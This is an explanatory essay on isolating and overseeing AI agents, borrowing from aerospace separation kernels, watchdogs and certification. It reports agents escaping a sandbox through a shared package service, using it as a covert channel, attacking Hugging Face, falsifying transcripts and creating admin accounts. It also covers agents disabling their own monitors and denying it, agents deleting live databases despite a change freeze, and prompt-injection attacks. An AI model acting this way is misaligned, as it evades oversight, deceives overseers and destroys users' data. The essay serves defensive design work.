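A team can apply the rule at the design stage without testing a model. But the rule covers attacks and not mistakes, so an agent that reads only trusted messages can still misread one and send a harmful command. Meta also warns that a person may approve a request without looking at it.

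The rule is coarse because it treats each property as present or absent. David C passes on a more precise rule from an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. Under that rule, a model that processes somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. While the satellite agent handles a customer's message, it could only book pictures for that customer. The planted cancellation would fail because customers can't cancel other people's bookings.

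### When the next step depends on the reading

Designs with a fixed plan look better on AgentDojo than they might in everyday use. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require this, averaging seven steps instead of three or four. The new tasks also contain helpful instructions from outsiders, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

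Li and colleagues tested ten defences and found almost all of them either too insecure or too restrictive for real use. CaMeL was among those that lost much of their usefulness, because its planner couldn't predict what the pages would require. Filters that look for suspicious instructions often blocked helpful ones too.

Progent is a lighter design that doesn't need a fixed plan. It checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and values. When Narisetty and colleagues tried it on a small open model, the share of standard attacks that worked fell from 26 to 4 per cent, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45 to 27 per cent. The researchers work for a small firm that develops security tools for agents, and they caution that results on such a weak model may not carry over to stronger ones.

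*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Planning for these agents is harder because the planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation that might come up. A typical plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

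Foerster and colleagues tested the defence on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without it. With the defence, the agent completed 28 per cent on the first attempt and 57 per cent when it had five attempts at each. The higher figure applies only if something can pick out the successful attempt and failed attempts do no harm. The second condition is reasonable in a test, but not when the commands go to real equipment.

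A fixed plan doesn't protect the agent from false information either. If an attacker makes the quarantined model misread the screen, the agent may follow a branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. Every action is still part of the plan, but the result may serve the attacker.

### What a closed list restores

CaMeL's plan gives an agent something close to a satellite's closed list of commands. Engineers can read the plan before it runs and work out the worst that each line could do. How much this helps depends on whether the commands have a fixed meaning. A pointing request always turns the satellite, and software can check that its coordinates are within a permitted range. A click on a screen might log in or delete a file, depending on what is at that point, and the text of an email has no permitted range to check it against.

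How much an agent loses by planning first also depends on the work. Satellite operators already prepare most commands in advance and rarely need to write a new one during a pass, so a scheduling agent would probably lose little. People use office agents partly because they can deal with the unexpected, and a fixed plan removes much of that benefit.

Even with a closed list of commands, an untrusted value can do harm inside a permitted command. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a transfer to a bank account that an attacker has chosen. The user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and the agent reads and pays it as planned. The attacker only had to change the account number, so a filter that searches for malicious instructions would find none.

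A satellite customer could ask for a picture of a harbour but give the coordinates of a military base. The tags would correctly record that the coordinates came from the customer, who is supposed to supply them, so a rule about sources wouldn't stop the request. As with the false angle on Qantas flight 72, the remedy is to check the value against an independent source. The company could look up the harbour on its own map and reject coordinates that are too far away.

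*Satellite Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for language models that help run satellites. The model suggests a sequence of actions, and conventional software with fixed rules checks whether it is physically possible. The flight software or the ground operators then authorise it according to safety classes that engineers set in advance, so the model doesn't decide how dangerous its own suggestion is.

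On the example satellite, the lowest class could contain requests for single pictures inside a customer's paid region, which the software would approve automatically. Wheel tests and changes to other people's bookings would go to the operator. Narisetty and colleagues warn that an attacker can also deceive the human approver, and that people stop reading requests when they receive too many. The company would therefore have to keep the higher classes small enough for the operator to examine every request in them.

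## Can an agent's computers and permissions be partitioned?

A safety class or an approval step protects a satellite only if the AI agent can't get around it. An agent that can run programs on the control centre's computers might change the rules there, or find an engineer's password and send commands itself. The agent's designers can ask the five questions that Vanlyssel and colleagues asked about NASA's flight software: where the agent runs, whose identity it uses, what it may call, who records its actions and what survives a reset.

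### Where it runs

An agent's language model usually runs on its provider's servers, while its tools run on a computer the customer chooses. The customer can partition only that computer, but doing so addresses most of the danger because only the tools can act.

A container is the lightest kind of partition. It gives a program its own files and a limited view of the machine, but all containers share one operating-system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose everything on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor underneath. Small virtual machines start in under a second, so an operator can create one for each task and delete it afterwards.

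Neither kind of partition limits which services the agent can reach over the network, and most agents need access to some. This weakness contributed to the most serious known failure of an agent's isolation, in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well an AI can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but let the agents install software from an internal package service.

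METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this service as a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had received unintentionally impossible tasks and wanted to learn how to trick the program that scored them. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials for its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

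Some of the boundaries worked at first. One agent gained full administrator rights in the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked it. It then got out through the package service, which those controls had to leave open.

OpenAI had already repaired that service on 5 and 6 July, when it took a compromised copy offline, blocked the flaws that agents had used and stopped giving new agents a shared credential. On 8 July agents found another way to leave messages, which needed only permission to install packages. METR understands that the service's makers never designed it to hide one user's activity from another. The message board was therefore a covert channel, like those in some separation kernels.

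OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk model code. It limits their network access both at the sandbox and around the whole cluster of computers, so that one failure doesn't let the code out. It also removed the package service from that environment. An operator that needs this service could give each agent its own copy, but this would require more storage and maintenance.

### Whose identity it carries

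A service that receives a command checks the credential attached to it, but usually can't tell whether a person, a script or an agent sent the command. The safest credential for an agent therefore covers one task and expires soon. On the example satellite, such a credential might allow bookings for one customer for the next ten minutes.

In April 2026, an agent with a much broader credential deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and reports a 30-hour outage.

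The cloud company Railway hosted the database. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the incident. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a long-lived token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the Railway account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but the broadest kind was the easiest to create.

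A token limited to a test environment would have prevented the deletion. A short lifetime would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it on a disk. Even a ten-minute lifetime does little to limit an agent that holds a valid token, because the agent can do a great deal of damage in nine seconds.

Railway has another connection for agents, which leaves no token on the disk because the user signs in through a browser and chooses the projects there. This connection gives the agent a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse those tools, so Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

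Each agent also needs its own identity. In OpenAI's research environment, many workloads had used the same credential for the package service. When agents share a credential, operators can't cut off one agent without cutting off all of them, and their records may not show which agent did what.

### What it may call

Replit, whose agent writes software from descriptions in ordinary English, had relied on the agent to obey instructions instead of partitioning its access. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

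SaaStr, Lemkin's company, counted eleven written warnings in capital letters, but the database would still run any command the agent sent. The test version of the software also shared a database with the live one, which Lemkin hadn't expected. The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored, but he restored it by hand.

Replit responded by separating the test data from the live data. Replit's documentation now states that the agent can't modify the live database. For most projects, the agent can still view the live data through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the test database's structure reach the live database only when the user publishes the software. The publishing tool flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

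Replit's separation is a real boundary, and it hardly hinders the agent, which rarely needs to change live records while writing software. But it doesn't restrict the software the agent writes. Once the user publishes that software, it can change the live database, and a bug could delete customers' records. The separation presumably also doesn't protect databases that users connect from other companies.

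When an agent needs to change live systems, the usual mechanism is approval by a person or a separate program. This works best if the approver holds the credential, because an agent that holds it can ignore an instruction to ask first. The approver should also see the exact command and what it will change, because the agent's description may be wrong. For example, Railway's dashboard collects many changes into a list that the user can inspect before any of them take effect.

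In OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, a second model reviews actions that need extra permissions and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the July incident. An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but flagging most dangerous actions is a low standard when commands can't be undone, and the reviewer may also be vulnerable to prompt injection.

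### Who records its actions

An investigator needs records that the agent couldn't edit. The simplest method is to write them outside the agent's virtual machine, for example at the network gateway or in the service that receives the command, and store them under an account that the agent can't use.

Agents' own transcripts are less dependable. In the July incident, agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The figure is approximate because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and it describes those agents as often unreliable.

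This was a change from earlier incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list it began before July, included 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its task and tried to hide something. No agent in those cases had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence.

In October, OpenAI described two agents that weakened their own monitoring during ordinary programming work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team on 3 October. A researcher had told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to turn off the alerts. The monitor kept recording, but nobody was alerted.

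OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October. Zorz (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* that the agent removed the monitor while copying part of one program into another. It also deleted a test that would have failed without the monitor and substituted one that failed if the monitor was present. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied it.

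OpenAI doesn't know whether the agents tended to avoid monitoring or merely followed their instructions too zealously. The difference matters less than it seems for the design of the boundary, because the monitor's settings were part of the software that the agent was allowed to edit. A careless agent could therefore remove the monitor as easily as a deceptive one. Sha's rule for the Simplex architecture, that faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, forbids this arrangement.

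The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off, so the programs ran unmonitored even though the agents themselves were still monitored. OpenAI has since instructed its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to end any workload that can't be shown to have adequate monitoring, which is probably the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on recognising such attempts.

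Even a perfect record of an agent's actions doesn't stop any of them. OpenAI also monitors some of its customers' agents, and in *Misalignment monitoring* it warns those customers that an action may be complete before the monitor detects a problem, in which case stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. On some types of connection, the system can only send an alert. OpenAI advises customers to keep human approval for actions with serious consequences.

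### What survives a reset

Deleting an agent's virtual machine and starting a new one from a clean copy removes any changes the agent made inside the machine, but not changes it made elsewhere.

On 19 July, agents built on a different OpenAI model found key material earlier runs had left in the package service. They used it to regain administrator access there, then gained control of a group of cloud computers. In response, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas agents had used for messages. They also began to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage. A clean restore has to cover every service the agent could write to, so somebody needs to list those services beforehand.

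Behaviour that a model learned in training can also survive a reset. OpenAI notes that the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while an earlier board was in use. In one training run that contributed to this model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more frequent as training went on. The habit may therefore have been in the model's weights, in which case replacing the virtual machine would not remove it. OpenAI later stopped all use of the model and moved the saved copies to restricted storage.

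The same question applies to backups. The command that deleted PocketOS's database also made its backups appear unavailable. Railway could recover the data, and it keeps off-site copies of customers' data for disasters. It now waits 48 hours before carrying out any such deletion, whether the request comes from the dashboard or a program. This delay has few drawbacks and probably prevents more harm than a better warning would, but it doesn't help if an agent has already sent data to somebody else.

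### A safety processor on the same chip

All these partitions depend on software that shares a processor with the agent's tools or that those tools can reach. Chips for cars and robots already separate the checking part in hardware. Nvidia's Orin, for instance, combines graphics cores for neural networks with a "safety island" of simple processor cores that has its own memory, clock and power supply. The island's cores work in pairs, and the two cores in each pair check each other, as in Ingenuity's flight processor. Texas Instruments puts a similar island in its TDA4 chips.

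A carmaker can have the neural network propose a steering angle and the island check it before the wheels turn. If the main processors crash, the island can still bring the car to a controlled stop. The island adds little silicon, and most of the expense is in its software, which developers have to write and check to the car industry's safety standards. Because the island shares a chip with the processors it monitors, one physical fault could disable them all, so many car computers have another safety processor on a separate chip.

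Like other simple monitors, the island can only check things that have a measurable limit. It could stop a delivery robot from hitting a wall, but it couldn't check whether the agent scheduling deliveries had cancelled the right one.

Servers have a cruder equivalent called a baseboard management controller. This small computer on the main circuit board lets staff cut the power even if the operating system has crashed. Most data centres already have these controllers, but they have a network connection and a history of security flaws, so operators have to keep them on a network that agents can't reach.

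### Confidential computing

Confidential computing isolates in the opposite direction, by preventing a computer's owner from reading the memory of a virtual machine running on it. Intel and AMD processors can do this by encrypting the memory, and Nvidia offers a matching mode on its data-centre graphics processors. Cloud companies sell this to customers who want to process data such as medical records on somebody else's machines. Language models often run only a few per cent slower this way, though the slowdown grows when a program moves a lot of data between processors.

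An agent's operator mainly wants to protect the computer from the agent, and encrypting the agent's memory doesn't help with that. Encryption could even do harm, because it would prevent a supervisor outside the virtual machine from inspecting what the agent was doing.

The technique is more useful for protecting the parts that oversee the agent. An operator could put the approval program and its credentials in a protected virtual machine, where an agent that had taken over the rest of the computer couldn't read them. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded, which is called remote attestation. A control centre could refuse credentials to any program whose statement didn't include the approved monitor. This check might have caught the workloads that OpenAI's agents launched without monitoring.

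Attestation identifies the software that started, but doesn't show that the software is free of bugs or that nobody has exploited one since. Protected data is also vulnerable to attackers with physical access. In 2025, researchers extracted it from Intel and AMD systems with inexpensive devices attached to the memory.

### Guillotine

Computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton have proposed hardware for supervising a dangerous model. Their design, *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), divides a server's processor cores into model cores and hypervisor cores, with separate memory for each. No wire connects the model cores to the hypervisor's memory, but a hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or switch it off.

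The model can't operate any device directly. It writes a request into shared memory and signals a hypervisor core, which examines the request and uses the device on the model's behalf. A circuit limits how often the model can signal, so it can't keep the hypervisor core permanently busy. The hardware also prevents the model cores from running any code that wasn't there at the start.

The supervisor can move the model through six levels of isolation:

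| Level | What happens | What it takes to reverse physically |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its normal, supervised connections | Nothing |
| Probation | The supervisor restricts connections or records more | Nothing |
| Severed | The model loses all connections but stays on for inspection | Nothing |
| Offline | All cores lose power and machinery disconnects the cables | Reconnecting the cables |
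| Decapitation | The system also damages the cables | New cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the hardware | A new installation |

Seven administrators control the isolation levels. Any three can tighten them, but five must agree to loosen them. Suppose a model had a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each administrator, independently of the others. It would deceive at least five about once in 5,700 attempts, and at least three about once in 39. The rule makes a wrongful release much less likely than a needless shutdown. However, the administrators' mistakes might not be independent, since one persuasive false report could deceive them all.

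The supervisor's software can tighten the isolation without a vote. The administrators' console and the hypervisor cores also exchange a regular signal called a heartbeat, and the system goes offline if the signal stops in either direction. This applies the principle of the satellite's watchdog timer to the cables. An attacker who stops the supervisor from sending its heartbeat therefore shuts down the model too.

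Guillotine is only a proposal. It would need new chips, and Mickens and colleagues also want mathematical proofs for the supervisor's software, like those for seL4. They expect Guillotine to raise the cost of running a model but don't estimate by how much. Its largest effect in operation may be to slow the model down, because language models do most of their work on graphics processors, and every request to a graphics processor would have to pass through a hypervisor core.

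Parts of Guillotine's design already exist separately. Amazon's Nitro servers, for example, handle network and storage traffic on cards that customers' programs can't control. No existing hardware supplies the component that decides when a model is misbehaving, and Mickens and colleagues leave open how it would do so. At Guillotine's standard isolation level, a model with a valid token could still have deleted PocketOS's database, because the request would have looked like any other.

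### Compute, permissions and shutdown

Giving an agent a separate computer is feasible now. Virtual machines are cheap, and for the most dangerous tests a company can use machines with no outside connection. Shared services are the difficult part, because they need the same scrutiny as the sandbox. A company that runs one agent with three tools can examine all of them, but a laboratory that runs tens of thousands of agents, with new software every week, will probably miss something.

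Permissions are harder to partition because the ones an agent needs depend on its task. Replit could take away its agent's write access to live data and lose almost nothing. But an agent needs write access if its task is to repair the live database or edit the program in which the monitor runs. Sometimes such a task can be divided so that the agent prepares the change and another program, which holds the credential, applies it. If it can't be divided, the remaining protection is a delay or a backup that the agent has no authority to remove.

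Shutting down everything that a large group of agents has started is much harder than shutting down one agent in one virtual machine, as OpenAI's timeline shows. A security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI ended the active ExploitGym runs on 20 July, a week after the Hugging Face attack. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with that family of models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

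OpenAI is building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type at once. Its staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That is much faster than in July, but 30 minutes is still far longer than the nine seconds it took PocketOS to lose its database.

Operators can also make an agent's authority expire by default. If its credentials last ten minutes and a supervisor outside its reach has to renew them, the supervisor can end that authority everywhere by not renewing them, even for copies of the agent that nobody has found. This fails if the agent has created its own accounts, as OpenAI's agents did, so the credentials must not let it issue new ones. The operator also has to decide what happens to work that stops halfway. A picture request can simply lapse, but an agent that loses its authority between suspending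 attitude control and restoring it would leave the satellite's orientation uncontrolled, unless the flight software restores control by itself.

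## Where does the comparison with aerospace fail?

The operators of the example satellite can cut power to its payload computer and still have a working satellite, but a company that cuts off its AI agent may lose the work it bought the agent to do. Agents also differ from payload software in how they fail, how often their tasks and software change, and what they can say to the people in charge.

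### When the untrusted part does the main job

With an agent, the least trusted component often does the main job. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe systems ranging from self-driving cars, which surround their neural networks with plenty of conventional engineering, to a general language model with a few prompts and tools, where the conventional software is little more than a wrapper around the model.

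Aerospace does have an answer in the Simplex architecture, whose backup must keep the vehicle safe but needn't do the main job. For instance, if the satellite's scheduling agent stops, the flight processor can carry out the bookings it has already stored while the operator adds urgent ones by hand.

That works only while somebody can still do the scheduling by hand. If the company has let its schedulers go, stopping the agent stops the business, so managers will hesitate to do it. An agent can become essential like this without any change to its software. EASA (2026) advises aviation authorities to ask whether the human role in an AI system is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. The satellite company could work without the agent one day a month to check whether its staff can still do the scheduling.

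A company can also separate finding an answer from checking it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that traditional software can check some answers that only AI can produce. Fitting 200 picture requests around sunlight, battery charge and ground contacts may be hard, but a short program can confirm that no two pictures in the finished schedule overlap and that the battery never runs low. The agent then does the essential work without the satellite's safety depending on trust in the agent. However, no such program can check whether an agent has given a customer good advice.

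### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

For large airliners, regulators expect any failure condition that would be catastrophic to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this target from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

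10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Testing can't confirm such a low rate, a central point in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). To be 95 per cent confident, a team would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

Engineers can reach the target for equipment by combining less reliable parts. Suppose two channels can each do the same job, and each fails once per 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

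10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

Now suppose that 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables both channels at once:

0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

The pair is now a thousand times less reliable and misses the target by a factor of 100. Even if each channel failed ten times less often, the pair would still miss the target by a factor of ten if 1 per cent of failures were shared. To meet the target with the original channels, no more than about one failure in 11,000 could be shared.

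Physical separation also helps keep faults independent. Rushby explains in *Composition of Critical Properties* that redundant units need separate fault containment regions for this reason. Separate power supplies and processors keep a short circuit in one unit from affecting the others, but they don't protect against a design mistake that the units share. This happened on Qantas flight 72, where the flight control computers used an identical rule. Even separate teams make some of the same mistakes. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 versions of one program, which programmers at two universities had written independently. Each version was very reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

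Two copies of one language model share everything they learned in training, so a planted instruction or a manual that misleads one will probably mislead both. Their answers can still differ, because the software usually picks each token partly at random, so a second copy may catch an occasional slip. Models from different companies are probably more independent, but they learn from much of the same public text. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two such models share fewer than one failure in 10,000, a team would have to examine about 30,000 failures and find no shared ones.

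Few agents need to meet the airliner target, because losing a booking is far less serious than losing an aircraft. If two models each get one task in 100 wrong and share a tenth of their failures, both fail on about one task in 900. That is a useful improvement for scheduling, though two independent models would both fail on only one task in 10,000.

### A component that looks for gaps

Failure rates describe random faults. An attacker, however, looks for a single input that defeats both channels, and an agent too determined to finish its task may do the same. A reaction wheel does not look for ways around its speed limit, so one might conclude that aerospace has no experience with components that do.

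The designers of separation kernels assumed hostile code from the start. Rushby writes that security engineers plan for "active malice rather than Mother Nature", a stronger threat than the faults that safety engineers usually consider. On the rebuilt Little Bird, professional attackers with full administrator rights in the camera partition couldn't get out of it. Containing a scheming agent is much the same task for the kernel as containing those attackers.

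Rushby lists five ways to keep components apart:

- Put them in separate boxes.
- Let them use the same machine at different times.
- Encrypt what passes between them.
- Verify that their code doesn't interfere.
- Have a separation kernel enforce the boundary while they run.

Engineers can verify code only when they have all of it, so verification won't work for an agent that writes new programs as it goes. The other four methods don't require anyone to know the agent's code in advance.

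Most agents don't run on a separation kernel, and the services they share seldom have comparable protection, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A large group of agents can also look for covert channels for longer than a red team could, and at much lower cost. Hostile components are a fairly new problem for everything that companies connect to their agents, though separation kernels have long had to deal with them.

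### New tasks every day

Engineers know what an autopilot is for before its first flight, so they can list every message it may send. A general agent might correct an invoice in the morning and write to customers in the afternoon, so a permission list that covers all its tasks will allow more than each task needs.

Permissions that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together, such as reading customers' files and sending email outside the company. With 40 tools there are 780 pairs to consider, not counting longer sequences.

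Bloomfield and Rushby say that for general agents it isn't easy to specify a correct result or check for one. When a system has a specific purpose, engineers can work out what harm it could do and how dependable it must be, but for a general agent they have no obvious place to start.

The best reply is that an agent's task may be new each day but usually stays the same while the agent works on it. The satellite company could prepare one set of permissions for bookings and another for monthly reports, and issue each only while the agent is doing that task. Unusual tasks would go to a person. Most office work probably falls into a manageable number of types, so prepared permissions could cover much of what agents do.

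Somebody still has to choose the right set of permissions for each task. If a language model chooses, an untrusted component sets its own limits, unless the company restricts its options and keeps outsiders' text away from it. If a person chooses, they will be tempted to grant a few extra permissions so that the agent doesn't stop halfway.

EASA suggests that authorities ask an applicant what high-level task an AI system supports, where its intended operational domain ends and what it should not be used for. A company with a scheduling agent can answer all three questions. A company that wants its agent to do whatever an employee might ask can't really answer the last one. It can narrow the agent's job, but then it loses some of the flexibility it paid for. This is probably the hardest objection to answer from aerospace practice.

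### Seven years for one standard

Certified flight software changes slowly because developers must show again that each altered part meets its requirements, but AI companies release new models every few months. A learned model also has no line of code that corresponds to a given requirement, so aviation needs new rules for judging it.

EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with a person and may act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no real-time human intervention. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. An aircraft system that acted as freely as many software agents do would be at Level 3.

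The main technical standard comes from a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The committee has existed since 2019 and was aiming to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on a draft that August. EUROCAE's *WG-114* shows that by October 2026 the target had moved to the end of the year.

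| Document | What it covers | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposed rules | General standards for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not yet answered them in September |
| EASA's second proposed rules | The same standards, fitted to each area of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come in September |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
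| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Developing and assuring equipment that uses machine learning | Draft; due by 31 December 2026 |
| Study of gaps in ARP6983 / ED-324 | Reinforcement learning | Draft; due by 30 June 2027 |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports the status of EASA's two rule proposals. The concept paper is guidance and not law, and EASA says this issue is the last in its current plan for AI. InnoCube and the X-62A could fly learned controllers without waiting for any of these documents, because European civil aviation rules don't apply to research satellites or American military test aircraft.

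A company can avoid some of the delay by certifying the boundary and leaving the model free to change, as InnoCube's wheel limits allow. Similarly, EASA's position is that AI-based tools that aviation organisations use in their own work may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, also propose changing how developers argue that a system is safe. They acknowledge that people see traditional assurance as slow and costly, and suggest building it up continuously as the system develops. Developers write an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about the system to evidence. Each step should follow logically from the ones below it, which makes the argument more rigorous and should also make it easier to find which parts an update affects.

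On the example satellite, one claim might be that the payload computer can never obtain more than one repeat picture per orbit. The evidence for this claim concerns a rule in the flight processor, so it remains valid when the image model changes. Another claim might be that the satellite discards few clear pictures. This claim depends on the image model, so the developers have to test it again after each update.

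Replacing an agent's model can still weaken evidence that makes no reference to the model. Suppose an agent ran for a year without getting past its permission checks. The checks could be sound, or the agent may not have been capable enough to find a gap in them. A more capable successor might find one in a day. A proof about the boundary would still hold after the update, but the old model's good record might no longer be evidence that the checks are sound.

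### The operator as a channel

Even a well-isolated agent usually reports to a person, who may have the access the agent lacks. An agent that can't send a telecommand can still persuade the operator to send it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares current models with human persuaders. In the first study, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the 56 elite debaters among the human persuaders, though the debaters had helped choose the policies and had spent about eight hours preparing. In a later study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

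The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still won, by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' own pace, about 50 words per message and a minute and a half per reply. In the first study, without those limits, it had averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once.

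Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it, but they didn't test this. Their participants were members of the public discussing policy, with no instruments and little at stake. An operator deciding on a wheel test has training, health reports and a good reason to be careful. The AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, which is mildly reassuring. But an operator may work with the same agent for months and come to trust it, whereas the conversations in the study lasted about 14 minutes.

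Engineers can narrow this channel as they would any other. Limiting message length would help, but it would remove only the AI's advantage over skilled people. The AI with limited message length did as well as the coached debaters, who still moved opinions by almost ten points compared with a neutral chat. A stricter design would allow the agent no free text. The agent would fill in a form with the command and its values, and ordinary software would calculate the expected effect and show it to the operator.

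A drawback of the form is that it may have no box for something the agent has noticed. The company could let the agent explain itself to one operator and require approval from a second, who sees only the form and the satellite's health reports. The agent could not then persuade the second operator directly, though the first operator still could. EASA similarly states in its guidance that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, a clear responsibility and a workable way to override the system.

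### Guard the AI or make it trustworthy?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast two approaches to these problems. In the "dependability" approach, which they prefer, engineers must understand every critical component almost completely. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so the engineers trust it as little as possible and guard it with layers of simpler systems. In the "trustworthy" approach, developers try to assure the AI itself, for example by controlling its training data, testing how it handles unfamiliar inputs and making its outputs easier to explain.

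Aviation combines guards with evidence about the AI model itself. EASA presents its first proposal as a set of specifications for "AI trustworthiness", and in its guidance it asks developers how they selected and labelled their data and how robust the model is. EASA also asks them to connect this evidence to the safety assessment of the whole system.

The best argument for making the AI trustworthy is that a guard often needs AI too. To stop a car from hitting a cyclist, a guard has to recognise the cyclist, and conventional software is bad at that. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and conclude that trustworthy AI and guards are both necessary. They suggest that the guard could use a different kind of AI from the system it monitors.

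How much such a guard helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's proposed commands is harmful, and the guard misses one harmful command in 100. If their mistakes are independent, one command in 100,000 is harmful and gets through. If the guard instead makes the same mistake as the agent in 30 per cent of the harmful cases, and still misses one in 100 of the rest, about one command in 3,300 is harmful and gets through.

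In their 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby go further, arguing that training can suppress a language model's faults but can't remove them all, because there are huge numbers of them and each one is rare. They urge engineers to "stop trying to align AI models in pursuit of Safe AI" and to design systems that use AI safely. Rushby's earlier work offers some support from aviation. The FAA certifies whole aircraft, engines and propellers, and examines other components only as parts of these, because no single component makes an aircraft safe. Similarly, even a very reliable model would be dangerous if it had a token that could delete a company's live database.

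Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to stop aligning models probably goes too far. In the guard example, an agent that proposes half as many harmful commands also gets half as many past the guard. Alignment matters even more where no good guard exists, as with open-ended tasks or conversations with an operator. They also expected the urgent danger to come from systems only a little more capable than those of 2025, and they considered human-level general AI remote. After the events of July 2026, those expectations look like a poor basis for planning.

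As agents become more capable, outside checks become more important and harder to build. Bloomfield and Rushby call for AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". A team can measure this with labelled pictures for a task such as recognising cyclists, but there is no agreed way to demonstrate it for a general agent's work, where people may disagree about the right result.
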